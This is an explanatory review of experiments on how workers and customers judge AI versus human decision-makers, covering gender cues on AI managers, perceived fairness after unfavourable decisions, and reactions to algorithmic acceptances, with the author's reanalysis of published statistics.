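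Experiments with human bosses suggest that women face the most bias when they deliver bad news. For *Do Workers Discriminate against Female Bosses?*, Abel (2019) hired about 2,700 American workers online to transcribe receipts under a fictitious manager with a male or female name. Some workers received feedback on whether their work was above or below average. Criticism reduced job satisfaction 70% more when it came from a woman, while praise made little difference. Abel's explanation is that workers don't expect criticism from women, since those in the sample were about twice as likely to associate criticism with male managers and three times as likely to associate praise with female ones. Workers in their twenties did not react more harshly to women.

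The penalty is not universal. In *The Effect of Manager Gender and Performance Feedback*, Abel and Buchman (2024) hired 2,228 Indian workers for the same kind of task and found that feedback from male and female managers had the same effects.

### Male and female managers in the robber game

Cui and Yasseri ran the original version of the robber game with 556 American adults. Each team of three had a human or AI manager, presented as female, male or of unspecified gender, with a representative image. To explain how software could have a gender, the researchers told players that they had trained each AI on data from groups of a single gender and assigned it that gender. Players may therefore have been reacting to the idea that a "female AI" had learned only from women, as well as to the label.

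Before the game, players rated every kind of manager about 7 out of 10 on average, with humans slightly ahead of AI. Afterwards, players who won the bonus raised their ratings and those who missed out lowered theirs. Cui and Yasseri report that the drop was largest for female AI managers.

They then ran separate regressions for women and men, controlling for players' age, education and earlier opinions of managers. The table shows the fairness results for players who did not get the bonus and who rated their own contribution the same as their teammates' on average. Each figure is the difference, on a scale from 0 to 10, between these players and players of the same gender whom a male human manager had picked for the bonus.

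| Manager who passed the player over | Women's fairness ratings | Men's fairness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Female AI | −3.47 | −2.87 |
| AI of unspecified gender | −3.60 | −2.00 |
| Male AI | −1.33 | −1.36 |
| Female human | −2.21 | −2.57 |
| Human of unspecified gender | −2.34 | −0.71 |
| Male human | −1.64 | −1.46 |

Cui and Yasseri tested each figure against the players whom a male human had picked, so their tests mix the effect of losing with the effect of the manager's gender. Comparing the rows directly gives a cleaner answer. Among players who lost, the female AI was 2.1 points behind the male AI with women and 1.5 points behind with men, an average of 1.8. If the groups were of equal size, the standard error is about 0.5, so this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. (These comparisons are calculated from the paper's regressions.)

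It is less clear that losing caused the gap. Players who won also rated the female AI below the male AI, by 0.6 points on average, and the difference between that gap and the 1.8-point gap among losers could be due to chance. The data also don't show that people punish a female AI more than a female human. Losers rated the female human 0.8 points below the male human, and that gap is not significantly smaller than the one for AI. On competence and willingness to work with a similar manager, men who lost marked the female human down slightly more than the female AI.

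The AI of unspecified gender did almost as badly as the female one, averaging −2.8 against −3.2, while the male AI averaged −1.3. The results therefore fit an advantage for a male label at least as well as a penalty for a female one.

### Players who thought they had contributed more

Cui and Yasseri also used contribution scores, which are a player's rating of her own work minus the average rating she gave her two teammates. If Ruth gives herself 8 and her teammates 6 and 5, her score is 8 − 5.5 = 2.5. A negative score means the player thought the others had done more. Players did not yet know who had won, so disappointment cannot have inflated the scores.

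Players with high scores judged the manager more harshly when it passed them over. Among women, each extra point lowered the fairness rating of a human manager by 0.75 points and of an AI manager by 0.44. Ruth would therefore rate a human about 1.9 points lower, and an AI about 1.1 points lower, than a woman who thought all three players had contributed equally. Among men, each extra point lowered the rating by 0.38 points for a human and 0.44 for an AI.

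The researchers could not assign self-esteem at random, so players who rate their teammates low might simply judge everyone harshly. But among the winners, a high self-esteem score did not significantly lower any rating of the manager. Equity theory explains the pattern better, because players who think they put in more than the others and got nothing have a grievance that winners do not.

Cui and Yasseri predicted that confident players would turn mainly against human managers. Only the confident women did, and the difference was barely significant. Cui and Yasseri suggest that women may expect more of human leaders.

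### Making a face out of noise

In their second experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the written description of the AI manager with a face. Choosing photographs would have brought in the researchers' own ideas of what a competent man or woman looks like. They used reverse correlation instead, a method that builds a picture from many small choices by other people. Brinkman, Goffin and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the informational value of classification images*, describe the usual procedure:

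1. Researchers start with a single base face, such as a blend of male and female faces.
2. They lay a random pattern of light and dark over it. A second copy gets the opposite pattern, dark where the first is light.
3. A participant sees both copies and picks the one that looks more like the target, for example a competent woman.
4. The participant repeats this many times, often hundreds, with new patterns.
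5. The researchers average all the patterns that the participant picked and lay the result over the base face. They can then average the faces from many participants.

Because the patterns are random, most of their features cancel out in the average, leaving those that influenced the choices. If people see darker eyebrows as more masculine, they will slightly more often choose patterns that darken the eyebrows when the target is a man, and the final face will have darker eyebrows.

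Han and colleagues gave each of the 152 people who made the choices one of four targets, a man or a woman of high or low competence. They then averaged the male and female results to get two ambiguous faces, for six in all. The 226 raters from the factor analysis gave the faces these average ratings (higher means more of the trait).

| Face | Competence | Femininity | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female, high competence | 6.61 | 7.08 | 6.16 |
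| Female, low competence | 5.74 | 7.50 | 6.39 |
| Ambiguous, high competence | 6.09 | 5.03 | 5.84 |
| Ambiguous, low competence | 5.12 | 6.11 | 5.37 |
| Male, high competence | 6.18 | 2.69 | 5.75 |
| Male, low competence | 4.28 | 5.16 | 4.73 |

The competence ratings came out as intended, but the low-competence faces were also blurrier and looked more feminine. Raters found the low-competence "male" face about as feminine as the ambiguous high-competence one. The female faces also looked warmer than the male ones, and more competent at both levels.

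Brinkman and colleagues warn that reverse correlation always produces a face, even when participants click at random, and that raters may see meaning in noise. They propose comparing the strength of the pattern with thousands of patterns simulated from random clicking. Han and colleagues relied on raters, who can confirm what these six images look like but not that another 152 people would have produced similar ones. *Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone et al., 2020) identifies a general problem of false positives when one group makes the faces and a second group rates them.

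### What the faces changed

The 1,348 players in this experiment saw one of the six faces and no description. As before, winning the bonus had by far the largest effect on all six ratings (partial eta squared from .059 to .084). The face's competence level significantly affected only how competent the manager seemed, and that effect was small (.003). Among players who lost, it had no significant effect on any rating.

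Some players thought the "male" face feminine, and some thought the "female" face masculine. Han and colleagues therefore grouped players by the gender they perceived rather than the one intended. A face counted as feminine if the player rated it more feminine than masculine, as masculine if the reverse was true, and as ambiguous if the two ratings were equal.

On this basis, players found feminine-looking managers more competent (effect size .009) and more trustworthy (.006) than masculine-looking ones. The effects were larger among winners, about .02 for both ratings. Among losers, neither effect was significant, though the one on competence came close (p = .056). Perceived gender made no significant overall difference to ratings of fairness, leadership, suitability as a teammate or willingness to work in such a team again.

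Grouping players this way reflects what they saw, but it loses the benefit of random assignment, because chance decided which face a player got but not whether the player thought it feminine. Players also rated the face's femininity after the decision, just before they evaluated the manager, so someone who had come to like the manager may have seen the face as more feminine as a result. The grouping also treats the two ratings as opposites, although they were only moderately negatively correlated (about −0.5, calculated from the paper's analysis of the two ratings). An analysis by assigned face would have been noisier but would have kept the random assignment.

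The images themselves are another possible cause. People who had received no decision found the female faces warmer and more competent than the male faces. There were only two faces for each gender, so an unappealing male composite could look like a general disadvantage for masculine AI managers.

Han and colleagues conclude that feminine faces have an advantage mainly after favourable decisions, and only when the face looks competent. Both qualifications rest on tests within subgroups, and no interaction in the experiment was significant. Comparing three kinds of face on six ratings, in four combinations of outcome and competence, takes 72 tests. Chance alone would make three or four of them significant. The paper reports eight, all favouring the feminine face, which is some evidence of a real preference but not of when it applies. The low-competence faces were also blurred, and only the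 high-competence faces included a clearly masculine version, which may explain why the gap appeared only among the high-competence faces.

### Three experiments with different results

| | Cui and Yasseri | Han and colleagues, text | Han and colleagues, faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 556 | 1,157 | 1,348 |
| Cue to the AI's gender | Stated gender, story about training data, image | "She", "he" or "the manager" | Generated face |
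| Other information about the manager | Human or AI | Written description of competence | Competence conveyed by the same face |
| Result for AI managers | Female AI behind male AI, especially after an unfavourable decision | No difference | Masculine-looking AI behind feminine-looking AI, mainly after a favourable decision |

The difference between the first two results is hard to explain by chance. In the text experiment, the losers' fairness ratings for "she", "he" and "the manager" differed by no more than 0.03 standard deviations (calculated from the F value), while the gap between the female and male AI in the earlier experiment was about 0.7.

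The difference between the two experiments seems more likely to come from the strength of the gender cue than from the descriptions of ability in the text experiment. Players in the first experiment read an explanation of how the AI had acquired its gender and saw the gender again while they waited for the decision. Players in the text experiment could easily have overlooked a single "she". In the lack-of-fit framework, evidence of ability should reduce gender bias, and every player in the text experiment read a description of the manager. But a description of a manager who struggles with complex problems should have left the bias in place or made it worse, and the female version of that manager did no worse than the male one.

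The preference for feminine faces is harder to explain with theories about prejudice against women. Manzi (2019), in *Are the Processes Underlying Discrimination the Same for Women and Men?*, points out that such theories also predict penalties for men in roles considered feminine, although researchers have mostly studied women. People may associate AI assistants with helpfulness and service, since voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa have often had female personas. A masculine AI might then seem out of place. But nobody asked the players whether they saw the AI as a boss or an assistant.

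Abel's idea about expectations fits part of both results. If people expect praise from women and criticism from men, they should judge a female AI more harshly when it refuses a bonus and more favourably when it awards one. Cui and Yasseri's results for losers fit the first prediction, and Han and colleagues' results for winners fit the second. However, winners in the first experiment preferred male managers on average, and losers in the face experiment did not rate feminine faces lower. No explanation accounts for all three experiments, and differences in the images and the analysis could explain much of the conflict.

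Both research teams suggest that designers consider gender-neutral AI managers, but their data give this advice little support. In Cui and Yasseri's experiment, the AI of unspecified gender did much worse than the male AI when the decision went against players. The ambiguous faces generally scored between the feminine and masculine ones, and many players still saw them as having a gender.

### Competence in words and in a face

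The difference between the effects of the written description and the face is clearer than any result about gender. Among players who lost, the more competent description raised the six ratings by 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations, while the more competent-looking face changed none of them by more than about 0.08. For suitability as a leader, suitability as a teammate and willingness to work in such a team, this difference would be unlikely to arise by chance alone. These figures are calculated from the published F values and compare two separate experiments, though both used the same game and recruited players on the same website.

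A weak difference between the faces does not explain this, because the 226 raters, who had only a face to judge, rated the high versions 0.7 to 1.4 standard deviations more competent than the low ones. The players also had an easier question, since it asked how competent the manager "appears" while the face was still on the screen.

Han and colleagues argue that a face directs attention to social categories and so reduces the weight of competence information. Their design can't show this, because no player saw both a face and a description, and the face experiment included no separate competence information. To test the idea, researchers would have to give everyone the same description and show half of them a face as well.

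A face may be poor evidence about software. A description makes a claim, however vague, about how the manager behaves, whereas a face on an AI shows only what its designer chose to draw. Players who had just lost a bonus therefore had little reason to take a capable-looking face as a sign that the AI had judged them well. This explanation would also fit the blame and trust theories, in which people who receive bad news look for reasons to accept or reject the decision, since a face gives them no such reasons. For an employer, the safer conclusion is that evidence of an AI manager's competence must be in words or figures to soften a refusal.

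## Unfavourable decisions: AI compared with a human manager

Every player in Han and colleagues' experiments had an AI manager, so the results can't show whether a human would have fared better after refusing the bonus. Choi and Chao made that comparison in six experiments with 2,794 participants. They conclude that an unfavourable decision seems fairer from an AI than from a human, while a favourable decision seems equally fair from either. Their evidence is fairly good for unfavourable decisions but weak for favourable ones.

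Researchers drawing on fairness heuristic theory expected people who had received an unfavourable decision to judge an AI more kindly than a human, because people think of AI as having no emotions or favourites.

| Study | Participants analysed | Situation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 students at a university in Asia | Imagined dispute with another intern | Wins or loses credit for a project and an offer to return |
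| 2 | 421 Americans on Mechanical Turk | Imagined dispute with a colleague | Bonus or no bonus |
| 3A | 248 Americans on Mechanical Turk | Imagined car accident at work | No penalty, three-month suspension or dismissal |
| 3B | 638 people from outside the US on Prolific | Same as 3A | Same as 3A |
| 4 | 218 students at a university in Asia | Real clicking task | Five extra practice rounds for everyone |
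| 5 | 1,092 people from around the world on Prolific | Imagined dispute with a colleague | No bonus for anyone |

### Disputes over an internship and a bonus

In the internship study, participants read that they and another intern both wanted the credit for a project. The company passed the case either to an HR manager with ten years' experience or to an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data. Either would look at similar past cases, both interns' earlier behaviour and company policy. Participants learned whether they had won the credit, then rated from 1 to 7 how fair, unbiased and impartial the decision-maker was. The bonus study used almost the same scenario, with a colleague in place of the other intern.

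The table shows how many points higher participants rated the AI than the human, with standard errors in brackets. The last column averages the two studies, giving more weight to the more precise one. This average is calculated from the published coefficients and does not appear in the paper.

| AI's rating minus the HR manager's | Internship | Bonus | Both studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an unfavourable decision | 0.72 (0.26) | 0.53 (0.20) | 0.60 (0.16) |
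| After a favourable decision | −0.23 (0.25) | −0.31 (0.20) | −0.28 (0.16) |
| Interaction (difference between the rows) | 0.95 (0.36) | 0.84 (0.29) | 0.88 (0.23) |

The interaction between decision-maker and outcome was significant in both studies, so the effect of who decided depended on whether the decision was favourable. An unfavourable decision lowered the HR manager's rating by 1.84 points in the internship study and 2.35 in the bonus study, but the AI's by only 0.89 and 1.51. Even when an AI decided, the outcome mattered more than the decision-maker.

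Choi and Chao predicted no difference between AI and human after good news, and they took the two non-significant results as support. But a non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small, and the human scored higher in both studies. The combined difference is 0.28 points in the human's favour (z about −1.8, 95% confidence interval about −0.58 to 0.03). This falls just short of significance, but it fits a small human advantage better than no difference. The 0.28-point difference also accounts for about a third of the interaction. An earlier conference poster, *Fairness Vs. Sociability* (Choi and Chao, 2021), reported that people reacted less well to an AI than to a human after good news because they found it less sociable.

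The AI's advantage after unfavourable decisions is harder to dismiss, because Choi and Chao found much the same result in two studies, only one of which excluded a large share of participants. In the internship study they excluded 66 of 243 people, mostly for failing to summarise the scenario or to recall who made the decision and what it was. Exclusions on that scale can make randomly assigned groups unequal. In the bonus study they excluded only 33 of 454.

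The scenario and the questionnaire both favoured the AI, though. The scenario was a dispute between colleagues, where the obvious worry is that a human manager likes the other person better. An AI has no friendships with staff. Two of the three fairness questions were about bias and impartiality, and none asked whether the decision-maker had understood the case or listened. A questionnaire covering all of Leventhal's rules might have shown a smaller gap, or none.

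### Penalties after a car accident

The next two studies left out the rival colleague. Participants imagined working for a transport company and causing an accident by speeding on the way to cover someone's shift. An HR manager or an AI system then let them off, suspended them for three months or dismissed them. Participants rated the decision-maker's fairness, how far they accepted the decision, and how committed they would feel to the company.

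Choi and Chao applied mediation analysis to these answers. This method estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step by multiplying the effect on that step by the step's association with the final outcome. In the bonus study, the interaction between decision-maker and outcome was 0.84 points on fairness, and the part that passed through fairness to acceptance was 0.61 points. Each extra point of fairness therefore went with about 0.73 points of acceptance (0.84 × 0.73 ≈ 0.61).

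In both accident samples, dismissal by an AI seemed fairer than dismissal by a human manager, which improved acceptance and commitment. This indirect effect was not significant after a suspension or no penalty. The second sample is more persuasive because Choi and Chao published their analysis plan in advance and recruited mainly Europeans and Africans rather than Americans. However, answers to the three fairness questions were less consistent in that sample (Cronbach's alpha, which is 1 for perfectly consistent answers, was .67, compared with .84 in the American sample). Some participants may therefore have thought the AI impartial without thinking it fair.

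A three-month suspension is also unfavourable, and it is not obvious why the AI had no significant advantage there. An employee who has crashed a car by speeding may think a suspension lenient and credit a human manager, but not an AI, with mercy.

### Lack of emotion as the explanation

In Study 4, students did a real task, clicking on dots as they appeared on a screen. They were told that either an AI or a research assistant would assess their practice round. If it was good enough, they could go straight to the final round. Otherwise, they had to do five more practice rounds first. Everyone got the extra rounds, however well they had done. After the final round, participants rated how objective, unemotional and fair the decision-maker was.

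Students thought the AI fairer than the research assistant, and those who gave higher fairness ratings tended to have higher final scores, allowing for their first score. Choi and Chao then tested a longer chain:

AI label → seems unemotional → seems fair → higher final score

This indirect effect was significant. The same chain with "seems objective" as the second step was not significant, although perceived objectivity did help to link the AI label to fairness. Choi and Chao conclude that people think AI is fairer because it seems unemotional. They reason that people see emotion as a main source of bias, so a decision-maker without feelings seems to have less opportunity to be unfair.

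The result for objectivity may have a statistical cause. The analysis included objectivity and lack of emotion together, so it measured only what each explained beyond the other. Many people probably think a decision-maker is objective because it has no feelings, and the analysis can't attribute that overlap to either quality. The task may also have contributed. Counting clicks requires little judgement, so a research assistant can do it about as objectively as a computer, but people don't expect the assistant to be free of emotion. In any case, a significant result for one quality and a non-significant result for the other don't show that the two differ.

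### What mediation analysis can show about cause

Random assignment supports a causal claim only about the label's effect on fairness ratings. Perceived fairness was not randomly assigned, so its correlation with acceptance, which was measured on the same questionnaire, could have other explanations.

Suppose Ruth loses her bonus to a colleague and accepts the decision because she thinks it pointless to argue with software. She then rates the decision as fair because it would be odd to accept something unfair. Her acceptance led to her fairness rating, but the analysis would still report an effect of fairness on acceptance. An easy-going person may also give high ratings on both questions, which strengthens the correlation even if fairness has no effect on acceptance.

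The clicking study has a more specific problem, because students gave their ratings after the final round. Those who had done well may have judged the five extra rounds, and whoever imposed them, more favourably. Performance would then have affected the fairness ratings, the reverse of Choi and Chao's account. The study does suggest that the AI's advantage extends to a real, if minor, annoyance, but it is poor evidence that fairness made people try harder.

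A proper test of the explanation would need to vary how emotional the decision-maker seems. Some participants could read about an HR manager known for keeping her feelings out of decisions, and others about an AI that expresses sympathy. If lack of emotion is the reason, then after bad news the unemotional manager should be rated better than an ordinary one, and the sympathetic AI should lose its advantage over human managers. Choi and Chao suggest studying an AI with emotional features, and they expect that empathy from an AI might make a refusal seem less fair.

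### A reminder that AI can copy human bias

In Choi and Chao's last and largest experiment, every participant was refused the bonus. The decision came from an HR manager, an AI system, or an AI system with a reminder that AI can learn to repeat human managers' biases because companies train it on large sets of their past decisions. This time, the AI and the manager worked from the same company manuals, which removed the AI's earlier advantage of ten years of records.

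Choi and Chao report that participants thought the AI was fairer than the manager (B = .14, p = .02), but that the AI with the reminder did not differ from the manager (B = .01, p = .86). They infer that the reminder reduces the AI's advantage. In an article for managers, Chao and Choi go further and write that people who had read the reminder reacted to bad news in the same way whether the AI or the manager made the decision.

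These coefficients don't measure the gaps between groups, because of how Choi and Chao coded them:

| Group | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| HR manager | −1 | −1 |
| AI | 1 | 0 |
| AI with reminder | 0 | 1 |

The regression is F = b0 + b1·X1 + b2·X2, where F is the fairness rating. Substituting the codes for X1 and X2 gives an average rating of b0 + b1 for the AI, b0 + b2 for the AI with the reminder and b0 − b1 − b2 for the manager. The mean of these three averages is b0, so b1 and b2 are the distances of the AI and the AI with the reminder from that mean. The AI is 0.14 above it and the AI with the reminder is 0.01 above it, so the manager must be 0.15 below it.

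| Comparison | Gap in fairness ratings | z |
|---|---|---|
| AI over HR manager | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| AI with reminder over HR manager | 0.16 | 1.5 |
| AI over AI with reminder | 0.13 | 1.2 |

These gaps are calculated from the published coefficients and do not appear in the paper. The z values assume groups of equal size, which gives each gap a standard error of about 0.10.

Choi and Chao's second analysis supports this reading. They gave the AI without the reminder the codes of −1, and the coefficient for the AI with the reminder was again .01, with the same p-value to four decimal places. If .01 were the gap between two groups, the AI with the reminder would be rated .01 above both the manager and the AI without the reminder. Those two would then have identical ratings, which contradicts the main finding.

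The corrected figures make the AI's lead over the manager about twice as large as the published coefficient suggests. They also weaken the claim about the reminder. The reminder lowered the AI's fairness rating by 0.13 points, a little under half of its lead, but both this reduction and the remaining lead of 0.16 could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the reminder's effect runs from a reduction of about 0.33 points to an increase of about 0.07, so the reminder may have removed the whole lead or done nothing. Choi and Chao acknowledge that an AI with known biases may fall somewhere between an ordinary AI and a human. Detecting a reduction of 0.13 points four times out of five would take about 1,800 people per group, five times as many as they had.

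Other evidence suggests that such information can matter. Choi and Chao cite research in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be evaluated by an algorithm, but lost that preference when they learned that algorithms are trained on past human judgements. The wording of the reminder also comes from earlier research, so its effect may be smaller in people who have already received a decision.

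Choi and Chao used the same kind of coding for the three penalties in the accident studies. In the planned replication, the published coefficients for acceptance are −.30 for suspension and .29 for dismissal, which leaves .01 for no penalty. The AI's advantage was therefore only 0.28 points larger after dismissal than after no penalty, with a standard error of about 0.23, which is not significant. The difference in the American sample is 0.79, with a standard error of about 0.42. Combining the two samples gives a difference of about 0.40, right at the threshold of significance. These figures also assume groups of equal size. The accident studies thus fit the pattern from the internship and bonus disputes but add less support than Choi and Chao suggest.

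### How large the advantage is

The AI's lead after unfavourable decisions was about 0.6 standard deviations in the internship study, 0.4 in the bonus study and 0.2 in the reminder study, again calculated from the published standard errors. The estimate fell as the samples grew from 177 to 421 to 1,092. Small studies often overestimate effects, because a modest effect in a small sample reaches significance only when chance has inflated it. The change of scenario may also explain the drop, because participants no longer had reason to think that the AI knew more once it and the manager used the same manuals.

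The best estimate of the effect of the label itself is probably 0.2. The competence description changed the losers' fairness ratings in the robber game by about as much, so neither would be enough to make an unpopular decision seem fair.

### People think AI is more impartial but still choose a human

Choi and Chao's explanation depends on people believing that AI is less biased than humans, and many do. Choi and Chao cite a 2022 Pew Research Center survey of Americans' views on AI at work. Among respondents who saw racial and ethnic discrimination in hiring and performance reviews as a problem, 54% expected AI to make things fairer and 13% expected it to make things worse.

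Believing that an AI is more impartial doesn't lead most people to choose one for themselves. Claudy, Aquino and Graso (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, asked 118 people to imagine applying to two companies. In one, an experienced HR manager would decide using personal judgement. In the other, an AI would decide using large amounts of data. On a scale from −10 (the human is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is more impartial), the average rating was 4.18. Yet 76.7% wanted the human to decide about them, perhaps because participants thought the human gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant explained that a machine "doesn't take into account my charm".

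An impartial judge appeals most to people who expect a biased one to be against them. In a second study, Claudy and colleagues had 369 people choose between a human with known demographic preferences and an AI with none to make decisions about hiring, layoffs, university admission and loans.

| The human's preferences | Chose the human | Chose the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Favour the participant | 63% | 37% |
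| Could go either way | 37% | 63% |
| Count against the participant | 19% | 81% |

The AI in this study was described as having no demographic preferences, which made it impartial by definition. The choice was less clear-cut in a third study, in which 318 participants imagined being a retail manager whom people in the industry either respected or looked down on. They then chose whether an AI or a human would interview them for a new job. Only 19.3% of those who imagined being respected chose the AI, compared with 41.4% of those who imagined being looked down on, so most participants preferred the human even when they had reason to expect prejudice.

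These choices fit with Choi and Chao's ratings if timing matters. Before a decision, a human manager's partiality is a risk, but it may also help the applicant. After a refusal, the applicant can no longer win the manager over and is left suspecting that someone else did. Chugunova and Luhan's players showed the opposite pattern, with most choosing the algorithm to divide their earnings and then rating human decisions as slightly fairer. But the human in that experiment was a stranger, so the players had no hope of making a good impression.

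### Results from other experiments

The closest support from 2026 comes from a game with real money. PublicPolicy.ie's *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally* describes research by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Whitehead reports in *People act more rationally when they think they are dealing with AI* that the proposer would keep 90 cents and the participant would get 10. Participants accepted this offer 49.2% of the time when they believed the proposer was an AI and 37.5% when they believed it was human. The researchers' mediation analysis attributed the difference to a belief that AI is driven by reason, which resembles Choi and Chao's account of lack of emotion.

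However, people may accept ten cents without thinking the split is fair. Rejecting a stingy offer from a person punishes someone who wanted the money, but it is less clear what rejection does to an AI. People may therefore have accepted the AI's offers more often because rejecting them was less satisfying.

The German topic-allocation study is the clearest case in which the pattern did not appear. Esch and colleagues expected students who were unhappy with their topic to judge an AI more harshly than a lecturer, but they found evidence against an interaction between decision-maker and outcome in either direction. This evidence was weakest for procedural justice, the type of fairness closest to Choi and Chao's questions, where the data were about four times as probable without an interaction as with one. But outrage averaged only about 2 on a scale from 1 to 5, so few students can have felt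 as badly treated as someone who is dismissed from a job.

In the online job application experiment that the University of Kansas describes, fairness ratings did not seem to depend on whether a manager, an algorithm or both made the decision. The experiment had about 40 people for each combination of decision-maker and outcome, so it would miss a difference of half a standard deviation nearly 40% of the time and would usually miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

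Other experiments contradict Choi and Chao more directly. Lochner and colleagues cite Thuillard and colleagues (2022), who found that people considered negative performance feedback less fair and more stressful when it came from a computer than from a person. *Fairness perceptions of algorithm-driven hiring procedures* found that applicants rated the algorithm lower after both favourable and unfavourable outcomes, and attributes this to their belief that it would not recognise what was unique about them. Choung, Seberger and David (2023), in *When AI is Perceived to Be Fairer than a Human*, also studied job applications with both outcomes but found an advantage for the AI. CUHK Business School's *Would you trust AI to decide your pay rise* describes three scenario experiments with nearly 700 people, who felt less committed to an employer when an AI rather than a manager handled their promotion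 or performance review. The researchers attribute this to feeling treated as a number. This reaction may differ from a judgement about bias, and Choi and Chao's questions would not have measured it.

Choi and Chao suggest that people's reactions to AI and human decision-makers depend on whether they stand to gain or lose something. A job applicant hopes to gain a new relationship with a company, so applicants may distinguish between AI and human mainly after good news. An employee already has a position to protect, so bad news is a loss, and employees may distinguish more after bad news. This could reconcile some of the results, but their experiments did not assign participants to gain or loss conditions, and the bonus in two of them looks more like a gain. Their article for managers also opens with a refused promotion, a decision that none of the six experiments included.

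## Favourable decisions and respectful treatment: where humans are preferred

After favourable decisions, Choi and Chao found that people rated humans only slightly higher than AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Other studies found that both customers and employees rated humans clearly higher. The results differ partly because many of these studies measured something other than fairness, such as respect, trust or opinion of the company.

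### Being accepted by a person

Gizem Yalcin, Sarah Lim, Stefano Puntoni and Stijn van Osselaer ran ten studies of how people react when a company accepts or rejects their applications. They summarise the studies in *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Participants usually learned that an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application for something such as a loan or a membership, and then rated the company. Those accepted by an employee thought better of the company, and were more likely to recommend it, than those accepted by an algorithm. After a rejection, it mattered less whether an employee or an algorithm had decided (Rotterdam School of Management, 2022).

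Yalcin and her colleagues also interviewed and surveyed managers from several industries. Most expected the opposite, that customers would mind an algorithm's rejection more than a person's but would not care who accepted them. Puntoni told Knowledge at Wharton that companies are often reluctant to let algorithms decide because they worry about customers' reactions when things go wrong. If the ten studies are right, whether an algorithm or a person decides matters more to customers when the decision is favourable.

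The researchers explain the pattern by how people assign credit and blame:

1. People treat the decision as information about themselves. An accepted application suggests a good credit record or high social standing.
2. After an acceptance, they want to take the credit for it.
3. This is easier if they think the decision-maker recognised their merits. They believe that an employee can do this, and that an algorithm reduces everyone to numbers.
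4. An acceptance that feels earned makes them think better of the company.
5. After a rejection, they would rather blame the decision-maker than themselves. They can accuse an employee of bias and an algorithm of ignoring what makes them different, so blame comes equally easily.

The third step is a little odd because, as Puntoni pointed out, people expect algorithms to be more objective than humans, so an algorithm's approval ought to be better proof of merit. Participants did not reason that way. Similarly, Claudy and colleagues' participants thought the AI was more impartial but still wanted a human to judge them.

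One of the ten studies suggests that people can feel recognised without much actual recognition. Participants applied to a country club, and all were accepted by a person named Sam, a plain algorithm, or an algorithm shown as a cartoon character named Sam. They liked the club more when the person accepted them than when the plain algorithm did, but the cartoon did about as well as the person. Yet the cartoon gave the algorithm no extra insight into applicants. Because nobody was rejected, the study can't show whether the cartoon would have hurt the club's reputation after a refusal.

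Telling customers that an employee was monitoring the algorithm did little to reduce the difference in their reactions. When the company didn't disclose whether a person or an algorithm had made the decision, customers reacted as if a person had.

### Surprisingly good and bad offers

Customers can also judge the motives behind a decision. *Bad News?* (Garvey, Kim and Duhachek, 2022) studied offers that were better or worse than customers expected, such as a return Uber ride that costs three times as much as the ride downtown. Customers reacted better to a better-than-expected offer if it came from a person, but better to a worse-than-expected offer if it came from an AI. The 2023 journal article of the same name measured these reactions as satisfaction and likelihood of buying.

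Garvey and colleagues argue that people see weaker intentions behind an AI's decisions. A person who charges too much seems selfish and one who gives a discount seems kind, but an AI seems less selfish or kind for doing the same. In an invented example, a person's apparent kindness adds 0.8 points on a 7-point satisfaction scale and apparent selfishness subtracts 0.8, while for an AI both effects are only 0.3. Customers would then rate the person 0.5 points higher than the AI after a good offer and 0.5 points lower after a bad one. The two gaps should be equal if customers respond as strongly to kindness as to selfishness.

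Choi and Chao's results from the internship and bonus disputes are compatible with that. The AI's lead after bad news was 0.32 points larger than the human's lead after good news, with a standard error of about 0.23, so the true leads may well be equal.

Yalcin's and Garvey's teams agree that people respond better to good news from a human, but they explain this in nearly opposite ways. If Ruth's manager gives her an unexpected bonus, she can think that she earned it or that he was generous, and the more she believes one, the less reason she has to believe the other. The explanations may differ because Yalcin's team studied applications and Garvey's studied prices. Approval feels like a compliment because an application is a judgement of the applicant, while a discount feels like a favour because a price usually isn't a judgement of the customer.

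This may also be why the teams disagree about bad news. A company profits from charging more, so people can easily suspect it of selfishness, and they suspect an AI less. A loan officer gains nothing obvious by turning someone down. In Choi and Chao's disputes, participants could suspect favouritism rather than selfishness.

Both teams found that people responded better to good news when the AI was more humanlike. According to *Bad News?*, companies can add human features to gain credit for a good offer or leave them out to avoid blame for a bad one. Garvey and colleagues describe using AI to get around customers' resistance to poor offers as an ethical dilemma for companies.

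### Respect, trust and dehumanisation at work

Bankins, Formosa and colleagues (2022), in *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, studied 446 North American workers, after excluding another 192 who failed an attention check. Each participant read up to three scenarios set in a fictional firm, in which either their line manager or an "AI algorithm" analysed the same data about them and made a decision on hiring, training, work allocation, a bonus, promotion or dismissal. The decision was either what the employee wanted or the opposite.

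Participants rated how respectfully the decision-maker had treated them, which is part of interactional justice, how much they trusted it, and how appropriate it was for this decision-maker to decide. They also rated dehumanisation, using statements such as one about being treated "as if I were an object".

| Average rating | Manager, favourable | AI, favourable | Manager, unfavourable | AI, unfavourable |
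|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect (1–5) | 3.88 | 3.29 | 3.06 | 2.92 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.78 | 3.31 | 2.98 | 2.72 |
| Dehumanisation (1–5, lower is better) | 2.53 | 3.42 | 3.05 | 3.62 |
| Appropriateness (1–7) | 5.49 | 4.41 | 4.55 | 3.54 |

After favourable decisions, participants rated the manager 0.59 points higher than the AI on respect. After unfavourable decisions, the gap was 0.14 points and not significant. Yalcin's team found the same pattern for opinions of the company. Bankins and colleagues did not test whether the gap depended on the outcome, but a rough calculation from the published averages and the 759 complete answers gives a difference between the two gaps of 0.45 points, nearly three times its standard error. The corresponding difference is 0.21 points for trust, which could be chance, and close to zero for appropriateness. Participants rated the AI about one point less appropriate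 than the manager after both kinds of decision.

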